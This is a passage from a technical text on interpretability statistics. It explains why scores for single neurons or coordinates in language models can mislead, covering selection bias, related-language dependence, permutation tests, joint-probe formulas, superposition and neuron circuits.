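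Selection can also create the appearance of specialisation. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in a second region correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection inflated only the two high figures, and with them the apparent difference between the sexes. Noise can produce the same pattern when someone picks the best neuron for word order and the best neuron for tone, then scores both neurons on both properties. With 2,000 unrelated neurons and 20 languages, each selected neuron would have an r² of about 0.5 for the property it was picked for and 0.05 for the other.

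### When the items are related

So far the items have been independent, but languages are not. The romanization experiment of Verma and colleagues includes Russian and Bulgarian, as well as Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, and often a script. If Russian is in the training folds and Bulgarian is in the test fold, a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters or Slavic words can "predict" the grammar of Bulgarian, because it is active for both languages and their grammars are similar.

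As an extreme case, suppose 16 languages belong to four families of four, and that relatives have identical activations and identical targets. There are then only four independent items, and 29% of unrelated units will have an r² above 0.5 by chance, compared with 0.05% for 20 independent items. An unrelated unit has an average r² of one third, and an average cross-validated R² of about 0.13 when one language is left out at a time. The cross-validated average would normally be negative, but here it is positive because the training data always include three copies of the test language.

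Pseudoreplication means treating dependent observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Probes on sentences can have the same problem, because a thousand tokens from 50 documents, or a thousand sentences built from ten nouns, are not a thousand independent items.

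The remedy is to hold out whole groups. All the languages of a family go into the same fold, so the probe has to predict the word order of Slavic languages without having seen any. For sentences, the groups could be documents, nouns or sentence templates. This leaves fewer independent test cases, which accurately reflects how little data there was. The method doesn't work for genealogical targets, since no probe can learn what "is Slavic" means from data without a Slavic language. A high cross-validated score for such a target means that related languages have similar activations. Holding out families also doesn't remove similarities between unrelated languages that share a script or have borrowed from each other.

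### Testing the whole procedure

The most general check on a maximum is a permutation test, which measures how high the maximum gets when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the full analysis and record the statistic of interest, such as the highest score or the average family-wise maximum.
2. Shuffle the targets among the items and leave the activations as they are. If there are several targets, keep each language's targets together, so that the correlations between properties survive.
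3. Rerun every step that used the targets, with the same folds, penalty and exclusions, and record the statistic again.
4. Repeat the shuffling B times and see how often the shuffled data do at least as well as the real data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard methods found "brain activity" in a dead fish, gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1)

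With 20 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 999 it is 0.001.

The permutation test compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle, so it accounts for the number of units and properties. It doesn't assume that units are independent, because shuffling the targets leaves the correlations between units intact. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of units, is too strict when many units are near-copies of each other. The permutation test also handles the one-language neurons, since their unusual activity is the same in the real and shuffled analyses.

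The researcher should shuffle targets between whole language families, because shuffling individual languages would break up the families and make chance results look weaker than they are. Exchanging whole families is simplest if they are the same size. With four families, two of which have the property, there are only six ways to assign it. Swapping the families that have the property with those that lack it doesn't change R², so p can never be lower than one third. No method of analysis can make that evidence convincing, so the researcher has to include more families.

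Shuffled targets test whether a unit is related to the property at all, but not whether the model learned that relation. *Dead Salmons* therefore also compares trained models with randomly initialised ones. Its joint probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance on every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. The words of a review already reveal a good deal about its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information.

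To get a corrected score, which a permutation test doesn't produce, the researcher has to select the unit in an inner loop. In each round of cross-validation, they set aside the test fold, score all the units on the remaining items, choose the best one, fit its slope, and only then predict the test fold. With 2,000 unrelated units and 20 items in five folds, the chosen unit will typically have an r² of about 0.59 on the 16 training items. Its predictions vary a lot but are unrelated to the test targets, so the score is around −0.6, compared with 0.38 in the earlier example.

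The result describes the procedure of choosing the best neuron, since each round may choose a different one. How often the rounds choose the same neuron is worth reporting. If five rounds choose five different neurons, the layer may well contain information about the property, but the data don't support attributing it to a particular neuron.

To compare sets of different sizes, researchers can repeatedly draw random subsets of the larger set that match the smaller one in size, then average their maxima. They can also compare each set with its own null, as Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. The study counted pairs of neurons, one from each of two language models, that were each other's closest match by correlation over about 10 million tokens. Larger models had more such pairs, but they also had more neurons to choose from.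 In untrained networks, the same procedure found few pairs, and their number didn't grow consistently with size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers scrambled which inputs corresponded to which. A larger pool of candidates therefore doesn't explain the growth.

The most direct way to test a winning unit is to fix the unit and its slope and score it on new items. Which items count as new depends on the claim. In their reply, Vul and colleagues acknowledged that they had recommended testing on new scans of the same people, and that testing on new people might be necessary. The difference is crucial for typological probes because each language's activation is already an average over many tokens. New sentences in the same 20 languages will give nearly the same 20 numbers, so a chance alignment with the target will replicate almost perfectly. Only a test on new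 languages, preferably from new families, can show that the alignment was a coincidence.

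## Why single-unit scores do not add up to the joint score

Suppose a researcher has thousands of independent sentences, and every neuron's score for grammatical number holds up on new ones, which rules out selection and chance. Two of the neurons score 0.36 each. A joint probe on both could still score anywhere from just over 0.36 to 1, because its score also depends on how the two activations vary together, which single-unit probes don't measure.

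### From correlations to the joint score

Rescale every unit and the target to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the column of correlations between the units and the target, and let C be the matrix of correlations between the units, with ones on its diagonal. A joint probe with weights w then has a mean squared error of

1 − 2wᵀr + wᵀCw

This is smallest when Cw = r, so the best weights are w = C⁻¹r. Putting them back into the expression leaves an error of 1 − rᵀC⁻¹r. Since the target's variance is 1,

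joint R² = rᵀC⁻¹r

O'Neill (2021) derives the same formula geometrically in *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation*, treating each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two columns of data.

The single-unit scores are the squared entries of r. If no two units are correlated, C⁻¹ has no effect and the joint score is the sum of the single-unit scores. Otherwise the joint score also depends on C and on the signs of the entries of r. A table of single-unit scores doesn't include C, and squaring removes the signs. The table can still show that some units are correlated. For example, if three neurons score 0.5 each, at least two of them must be correlated, because the scores add up to 1.5 and R² can't exceed 1.

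C has an inverse only if no unit is an exact weighted sum of the others, which requires more items than units. With 2,000 neurons and 20 languages, a joint least-squares probe can normally fit any target perfectly. Even with 10,000 sentences, 2,000 neurons unrelated to the target reach an in-sample joint R² of about 0.2. A joint probe fitted to too few items can score lower on held-out data than the best single neuron. The examples below avoid this problem by using true correlations, as if the data were unlimited.

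### Two units

For two units whose correlation with each other is ρ, the formula becomes

joint R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ)/(1 − ρ²)

| Case | r₁ | r₂ | ρ | Sum of single-unit scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Independent noise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Uncorrelated units | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Suppression | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

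In the redundant pair, either neuron alone explains 36% of the variance in number, and the two together explain 38%, so the second neuron adds only 2 percentage points to the first. Someone who saw only the two single-neuron scores might mistake the pair for two separate sources of information about number.

The scores add up when ρ is 0. This looks like the neutral case, but it is a rather special one. Two neurons that are both more active on plurals are correlated for that reason alone, so they can be uncorrelated overall only if the rest of their activity is negatively correlated, here at about −0.56. If the rest of their activity is independent, ρ is 0.36 and the joint score is 0.53. Under independent noise, the quantities that add up are the ratios of explained to unexplained variance:

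R²/(1 − R²) = Σ rⱼ²/(1 − rⱼ²)

Ten neurons of this kind, each with a score of 0.36, have a joint score of 0.85.

In the suppression pair, the second neuron predicts nothing by itself, but it shares much of the first neuron's irrelevant variation. The joint probe subtracts that variation, and the score almost doubles. O'Neill calls this effect enhancement and notes that some statistics textbooks wrongly say it is impossible. It also occurs in real data. In a regression of death rates in 53 small American cities on four predictors, the single-predictor scores add up to 0.132 and the joint score is 0.144, although the regression as a whole was not statistically significant.

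More correlation between units doesn't always mean more redundancy. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) illustrate suppression with graphs that show how R² changes with ρ. If r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 0.4, the joint score is 0.52 at ρ = 0 and falls to 0.36 at ρ = 0.67, where the second unit adds nothing. It then rises to 0.46 at ρ = 0.9, where the units are so similar that the difference between them is informative.

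When units are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the joint score among them. Even if we measure how much each unit adds to a probe that already has the other, the gains need not sum to the joint score. In the redundant pair, each neuron adds 0.02, which leaves most of the joint score of 0.38 unassigned. In the suppression pair, the neurons add 0.71 and 0.35, which together exceed the joint score.

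### A perfect probe from units that score almost nothing

Suppression can be far stronger than in the table. Let y be grammatical number and z the length of the sentence, and suppose they are independent and have equal variance. Two neurons have the activations

x₁ = z + 0.1y and x₂ = z

The first neuron's score for number is about 0.01, because length makes up nearly all of that neuron's variance. The second neuron's score is 0. But 10x₁ − 10x₂ equals y exactly, so the joint score is 1. A researcher who concluded from the two separate scores that these neurons carry no information about number would be wrong.

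O'Neill's analysis of principal components shows where the information is. Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of the units, ordered by how much of the units' variance they capture. If λₖ is the variance of component k and Sₖ its correlation with the target, then

joint R² − sum of single-unit scores = Σ (1 − λₖ)Sₖ²

The λₖ average 1, so components with less than average variance push the joint score above the sum of the single-unit scores, and components with more push it below. In the example, nearly all the information about number is in the difference between the two neurons, a component with 0.25% of their total variance. Some researchers keep only the largest principal components before fitting a joint probe, to save computation or avoid overfitting, but here that would discard nearly all the information about number.

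A ridge penalty can also lower the joint score, because weights of 10 and −10 incur a large penalty. With λ = 1, the joint ridge probe's in-sample R² is about 0.14 for 16 items and nearly 1 for 10,000. A low joint ridge score may therefore mean only that the penalty was too strong for the amount of data.

If each neuron also had independent noise with just a tenth of the standard deviation of z, the cancellation would be imperfect and the joint score would drop from 1 to 0.33. That is still more than 30 times the better neuron's own score, but real layers are unlikely to contain many pairs that cancel this well.

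The example also matters for choosing units. A common practice is to rank variables by their individual scores and drop the lowest before fitting a joint model. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) defends this ranking as fast and fairly resistant to overfitting, and shows that it can remove a variable that is useless alone but helps in combination with others. In the example, it would remove x₂ and probably x₁. If the coefficient of y were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the joint score would still be 1, but the first neuron would score 0.0001, well below the 0.0012 that the best of 2,000 unrelated neurons typically reaches by chance on 10,000 sentences.

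Searching every combination of units is impractical. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* that the 768 units of a BERT representation have 2⁷⁶⁸ possible subsets. The usual compromise is a greedy search, which adds whichever unit improves the probe most at each step, but this can miss the best pair. Suppose a third neuron with independent noise scores 0.3 on its own. A greedy search would pick that neuron first and then x₁, for a joint score of about 0.3, although x₁ and x₂ together score 1.

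### Shared variation in a large layer

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in recordings from many brain cells. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, distinguish two kinds of correlation between neurons. Signal correlation means that their average responses to different stimuli are similar. Noise correlation means that their responses vary together across repeats of the same stimulus. A language model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations whenever it reads the same sentence, so for a probe, "noise" is everything else that differs between sentences with the same label, such as tense, length and vocabulary.

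An example from Guyon and Elisseeff, adapted here to neurons, shows how much noise correlation matters. Two neurons each average 1 on plurals and −1 on singulars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Each neuron scores 0.5 alone, whatever their noise correlation c, but their joint score is 2/(3 + c). When c is 1, the neurons are copies and the joint score stays at 0.5. When c is 0, averaging the neurons reduces the noise, and the joint score is 0.67. As c approaches −1, the noise in one neuron cancels the noise in the other, and the joint score approaches 1.

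With many neurons, even a small noise correlation can be the main influence on the joint score. The table gives joint scores for 1,000 neurons that each score 0.01 for number, assuming every pair has the same noise correlation.

| Noise correlation | How the neurons respond to plurals | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All more active | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | All more active | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | All more active | 0.09 |
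| 0.1 | Half more active, half less active | 0.92 |

A probe on a thousand neurons that are each nearly useless is excellent if their noise is independent, but poor if the noise correlation is 0.1. With that correlation, adding more neurons of the same kind would never raise the score above 0.092. The same correlation would be easy to overlook in a single pair, where it lowers the joint score only from 0.020 to 0.018. Averbeck and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of brain cells tuned to different stimuli. Correlations of at most 0.1 reduced the information in a pair by less than 1%, but the information in a few thousand cells by a factor of almost 25.

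The last row of the table has the same noise correlation as the one above it but ten times the joint score. When half the neurons respond in the opposite direction, the probe subtracts their responses from those of the other half, which removes the shared noise and keeps the signal. The size of the correlations alone therefore does not predict their effect. Panzeri, Moroni and colleagues (2022), in *The structures and functions of correlations in neural population codes*, emphasise how correlations between neurons relate to similarities in their tuning. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews recordings from the retina and cortex in which particular noise correlations improved the code.

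Averbeck and colleagues describe a way to measure the effect that also works easily for probes. The researcher shuffles each neuron's activations among the plural sentences, using a different order for each neuron, then does the same with the singular sentences. This removes the noise correlations but leaves every single-unit score unchanged. If a joint probe fitted to the shuffled activations does better than one fitted to the originals, the neurons overlap more than one would expect from their single-unit scores. If it does worse, the original probe was using the correlations. Averbeck and colleagues caution against using the shuffled score to estimate the information in the real population, as many studies had done because it is difficult to record many cells at once. Researchers studying a language model don't have this difficulty, since they can record every unit on every sentence.

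### When every linear probe fails

Suppression requires at least one unit with a nonzero correlation with the target. If every entry of r is zero, then rᵀC⁻¹r is also zero, whatever the correlations between the units. The units may still carry information about the target in a form that no linear probe can read.

The "wig" and "leg" strings were an example of exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Grammatical number can give the same structure. Suppose one neuron is 1 when the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, another neuron does the same for the verb, and the target is whether the subject and verb disagree in number, as in "the parents is". If all four combinations are equally common, the single-unit scores and the joint score are again 0, although the two activations completely determine the answer.

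Adding a third neuron, x₃, that is active only when subject and verb are both plural raises the joint linear score from 0 to 1, because disagreement equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. Alone, the third neuron scores 0.33, and the other two still score 0. The third neuron adds no information, since x₃ is the product of x₁ and x₂, but it puts the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Joint linear scores that rise from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a change of format rather than new information. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest adding products of variables when a researcher suspects such interactions, although a layer of 2,000 neurons has about two million pairwise products.

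### Weights and patterns

Single-unit scores can miss a lot, but using the weights of the joint probe to find the units that carry the information leads to the opposite error, because a unit that only cancels noise can get a large weight too. The second neuron in the sentence-length example, with its weight of −10, is such a unit. Stańczak and colleagues note that earlier work on individual neurons had used the absolute size of the weights to find informative units.

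*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-channel example in which the classes differ only in the first channel, which correlates with the class at 0.83. The optimal linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first.

A unit that carries the information can also get a weight of zero, or one with the opposite sign to its correlation with the label. For two standardised units, the weight on the second is (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²). If r₁ is 0.6, r₂ is 0.54 and ρ is 0.9, that weight is 0, although the second unit has a single-unit score of 0.29. If r₂ is 0.4 instead, the weight is −0.74. The unit is more active on plurals, but higher activity moves the probe's prediction towards singular.

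Haufe and colleagues explain these results by separating two questions. The weights, which they call a filter, are instructions for extracting the signal from the units. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and a single weight can serve either purpose or both. The activation pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each unit. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the units and ŷ the probe's prediction, the pattern is

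a = Σw/var(ŷ)

In the sentence-length example, Σ has the rows (1.01, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (10, −10) gives (0.1, 0), and var(ŷ) is 1. The pattern is therefore 0.1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which matches the amount of y in each neuron's activation.

Finding where the signal appears doesn't require a joint probe. The weights of a least-squares probe are w = Σ⁻¹cov(x, y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units' activations. Multiplying the weights by Σ gives cov(x, y), the covariance of each unit with the target, which can be computed one unit at a time. For ordinary least squares, a joint probe therefore predicts the target better but shows nothing more about where the signal appears than a separate analysis of each unit. With a ridge penalty or a logistic classifier, the equivalence is only approximate.

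Haufe and colleagues compared the methods by simulating 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 datasets, logistic classifiers consistently put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal. Their weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The patterns computed from those weights and the single-channel covariances both correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

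Haufe and colleagues argue that penalties that set most weights to zero don't solve the problem, because a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels. If a layer contained ten identical plural detectors, a sparse probe could give a non-zero weight to only one of them.

Single-channel correlations did less well than covariances in the simulation, at 0.87. They nearly missed the upper left corner, where the distractor obscured the signal. Single-unit scores have the same weakness because they are squared correlations. A neuron with the activation y plus noise of standard deviation 3 scores 0.1, while a neuron with 0.1y plus noise of standard deviation 0.1 scores 0.5, though the first contains ten times as much of y. Covariance measures how much a unit's activation changes with the property, while the score measures how reliably one can read the property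 from that unit alone. But covariance, like the difference of means, depends on the scale of the activations, so a unit with very large activations can rank first even if it correlates only slightly with the target.

A pattern can also reflect other features that correlate with the labels. If most plural sentences in the data are in the past tense, neurons that respond only to tense will appear in the pattern for number, as they would in the single-unit scores.

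### What a table of scores does support

A high single-unit score that holds up on new items shows that the layer contains linearly readable information about the property. With enough data, a joint probe will score at least as high, because it could put all its weight on that one unit. So if a well-fitted joint probe scores near zero on plenty of data, no unit in the layer has a high score. But low scores for every unit don't imply a low joint score, as the sentence-length example showed.

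Many high scores show that many units correlate with the property. Whether each unit contributes separate information depends on C, which is easy to compute from recorded activations. O'Neill's principal components give bounds on the joint score. It is at least the sum of the single-unit scores divided by the largest λₖ, and at most that sum divided by the smallest. For the redundant pair, the largest λₖ is 1.9 and the lower bound is 0.72/1.9 = 0.38, which is also the actual joint score. In a layer with thousands of correlated units, the smallest λₖ is usually close to zero, so the upper bound is of little use and finding the joint score requires fitting the joint probe.

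As the coloured shapes showed, a joint score well above every single-unit score doesn't establish that a representation is distributed. The ten neurons that score 0.36 each and 0.85 together could all be dedicated plural detectors. Jalouzot and colleagues found that whole-layer models outperformed single-unit models in every layer of BERT, and took this as a sign that at least some linguistic information is distributed. But redundant units could produce the same gap, because the models predicted distances between the activations of different sentences, and a distance computed over 768 units averages out much of the variation specific to each unit.

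Jalouzot and colleagues found that, for the linguistic features that mattered most in their analysis, linear classifiers were at ceiling in every layer. But the typical single-unit score fell from the fourth layer on, and a growing number of outlier units scored far above the rest. The single-unit scores therefore reflected a change in how the layers are organised that the joint scores did not. However, single-unit scores depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes would change r and C, and therefore the single-unit scores, but not the joint least-squares score.

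## How the choice of units changes the scores

Researchers can describe the same activations with different sets of axes, and the single-unit scores depend on which set they choose. Low scores for every unit can therefore mean that the property is spread out, or merely that the chosen axes play no special role in the model.

### Rotating the axes

Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates of equal variance, x₁ and x₂, and the target y equals x₁. The single-unit scores are 1 and 0. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

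u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each correlate with y at 0.71, so both score 0.5. The joint least-squares score is still 1, because (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals y. One table suggests a dedicated unit and the other an even split, though the layer contains the same information in both cases.

Here the two single-unit scores add up to 1 before and after the rotation, because the coordinates stay uncorrelated. If x₁ and x₂ have unequal variances, rotation makes the coordinates correlated. For example, when x₂ has nine times the variance of x₁, the rotated coordinates score only 0.1 each.

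Some joint probes depend on the axes too. The lasso depends on them because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which can change when the axes rotate. In the first example, that sum rises from 1 to 1.41 for the same predictions. Ridge regression also does if the researcher first scales each unit to the same variance, because the variances change with the axes. A least-squares probe doesn't depend on the axes, because rotating its weights along with the activations leaves every prediction unchanged. Ridge regression on unscaled activations doesn't either, because the rotation also preserves the sum of the squared weights.

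The table shows in-sample scores for the case of unequal variances, with 16 items and a deliberately strong penalty of λ = 16.

| Probe | Original axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit, no penalty | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Joint least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Joint ridge, unscaled activations | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Joint ridge, each unit scaled | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Joint lasso, unscaled activations | 0.75 | 0.50 |

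Scaling each unit helps with single-unit ridge probes, but it makes a joint probe's score depend partly on the choice of axes.

### One direction in 4,096 dimensions

The effect is much larger in a realistic number of dimensions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, as many coordinates as the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has, and the target is the activity along one random direction:

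y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

If the squared weights add up to 1, a probe on coordinate j alone has an R² of wⱼ². The average across the 4,096 coordinates is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, and the highest is about 0.0035. A probe on all the coordinates together has an R² of 1.

With 1,000 sentences, the best of 4,096 unrelated coordinates would score about 0.013 by chance, so a researcher who scored each coordinate would find nothing. Yet the property occupies a single direction, and the axes can be rotated so that one coordinate scores 1 and the rest score 0. The tiny scores show only that this direction is not close to any of the original axes, which is true of almost every direction in such a large space. Whether a representation uses many units for each item therefore depends on the choice of units.

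### Why an MLP neuron differs from a residual-stream coordinate

The current account of which axes matter comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which calls a basis privileged if something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Word embeddings have no such basis, because multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹ changes the embeddings' coordinates but not the model's outputs.

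Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream in the same category. Transformers normalise the residual stream before reading from it, so not every matrix M works, but rotations do. *ARO* (2026) explains that RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, gives the same result whether one rotates before or after it. Rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream therefore leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising, which breaks this symmetry, but one can first merge the gains into the next weight matrix. So two models can give identical outputs for every input and have very different single-coordinate scores.

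The same trick fails for MLP neurons, because mixing them, unlike swapping them, changes what the layer computes. If two neurons have values of 1 and −1 before a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, their activations are 1 and 0. If we rotate the two values by 45 degrees, apply the nonlinearity and rotate back, we get 1 and −1 instead.

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a single unit represents something, but it doesn't guarantee that any unit does. A joint probe doesn't need a privileged basis. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature that later parts of the model read through a linear map must lie in the same subspace in every context. Under their argument, that subspace doesn't have to align with the coordinate axes.

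A small transformer trained on modular division, with a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one, reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, even where a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain these polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features represented this way interfere with each other, since each active feature looks like slight activity in many others. The interference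 is small if few features are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse. The experiments used small networks that had to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

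Superposition limits joint linear scores as well as single-unit ones. If m uncorrelated features share n dimensions, their joint R² values add up to at most n. For example, if five such features vary equally and are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, each gets a joint R² of 2/5. The networks did better than this score suggests because a nonlinearity at the output filtered out weak interference.

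A larger example shows how much the measure matters. Suppose 100,000 features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and each takes the value 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 otherwise. About 100 features are active at a time, and their interference along any one feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A joint probe detects whether a feature is active with an AUC of nearly 1. But its R² on ordinary text is only 0.04, because the feature is so rare that interference makes up most of the variance. If half of the test items contain the feature, the joint R² rises to 0.91, while the average single coordinate still has an R² of only about 0.0025, and the best about 0.035.

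*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition in the residual stream from superposition among MLP neurons. In the residual stream, superposition stores features that the model has already computed. MLP neurons have to compute with more features than there are neurons, which is harder to analyse because interference can also affect the results of the computation.

### Are residual-stream coordinates really arbitrary?

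The symmetry argument shows that the model's function does not require particular residual-stream axes, but training could still favour some. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 models from six families. For each target, they picked the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on training items and measured that coordinate's correlation on held-out items. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the activations. The number of coordinates is the same before and after rotation, so the selection step itself cannot favour the original axes.

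The original axes scored slightly higher than randomly rotated ones. When the targets were the coordinates of another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For linguistic targets, the gap ranged from 0.018 for syntactic acceptability to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses. The original axes did better in all 12 models for syntactic acceptability, and in at least nine for every other linguistic target.

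The researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the original axes on the linguistic targets. One rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks worked about as well as a separate one for each. So some axes would give much higher single-unit scores than the ones training produced.

The advantage of the original axes seems to be mostly learned. In five small Pythia models, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training. A possible cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately, so it does not treat all directions alike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions the same explanation.

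De Varda and colleagues also found that the original axes of two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed matched better than rotated axes did, by about as much as for models from different families. This qualifies the rotation hypothesis in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which holds that transformers of the same architecture trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, except along directions that shared input and output weights hold in place. If the rotation were completely random, the original axes would match no better than rotated ones.

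A high residual-stream score is informative, but low scores provide little evidence about how the model organises a property. Repeating the analysis on a few random rotations of the same activations takes little compute and shows how many of the scores are better than those of arbitrary axes.

### Circuits of MLP neurons

The case for scoring MLP neurons is stronger, and the best evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who asked how few units a language model needs for subject–verb agreement. A set of units that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit. Most researchers had built circuits from SAE latents because they believed neurons were too entangled.

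They used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each. The sentences in a pair differ in the number of the subject. The outcome m is the difference between the model's logits for the correct and the incorrect verb form. The experiment had three steps:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to m, using gradients.
2. Keep the k units with the largest contributions and set all other candidates to their average activation.
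3. Measure m again on the held-out sentences.

With m(C) for the outcome when only circuit C is intact, m(M) for the full model and m(∅) for the model with every candidate unit averaged out, they define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A second measure, completeness, is computed by replacing the circuit's activations with their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. It should be 0, since otherwise units outside the circuit can do the same job.

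Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. The same was true of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. This fits the account of privileged bases, because the down-projection turns each neuron's activation into a vector that can affect all 4,096 output coordinates. If one neuron encodes number perfectly and writes along a random direction, each output coordinate receives on average only 1/4,096 of the variance the neuron writes, so a code that is sparse in the neurons can look dense in the MLP outputs.

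With the standard method of estimating contributions, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. RelP, a method that replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations when computing gradients, eliminated this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also held when the researchers selected units without using the paired sentences.

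A second experiment tested the chat version of the same model on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

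Part of the evidence that neurons are a poor basis came from using MLP outputs instead of MLP activations. Single-unit probes of neurons should use the activations before the down-projection.

However, the 200 neurons account for the difference that number makes, not for the whole computation, because averaging over sentences built from one template preserves whatever those sentences have in common, and attention keeps running as usual. Many of the neurons also respond to other things. One neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Such a neuron can matter for number and still have a modest single-unit score on varied text. Subject–verb agreement is also very common in English, so one would expect a model to have dedicated neurons for it more than for most other properties.

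### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues call neurons they matched across separately trained models "Rosetta neurons". In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. If the exponent is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by almost 80%.

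The average selectivity of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of other neurons stayed near zero. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by how strongly each neuron's output weights favour a small set of vocabulary tokens. This measure describes what a neuron promotes rather than what activates it, and they treat it as a proxy.

The researchers tested a Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, and it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. They had found the neuron on a different dataset, so the high score doesn't come from choosing the neuron on the test data. Another neuron from the same model, which was also active on JavaScript but had no match in other models, scored 0.09, slightly above the 0.06 from random selection.

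To explain the trends, they propose a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Features have a rank r, with 1 for the most important, and their importance falls off as r^−β. For each feature, s is the variance that it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance that everything else contributes. The best allocation turns out to be

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and 0 for the rest. If the features are uncorrelated, a single-unit probe on that neuron has an R² of s/(1 + s), so the theory implies

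best single-unit R² = 1 − (r/r₀)^β

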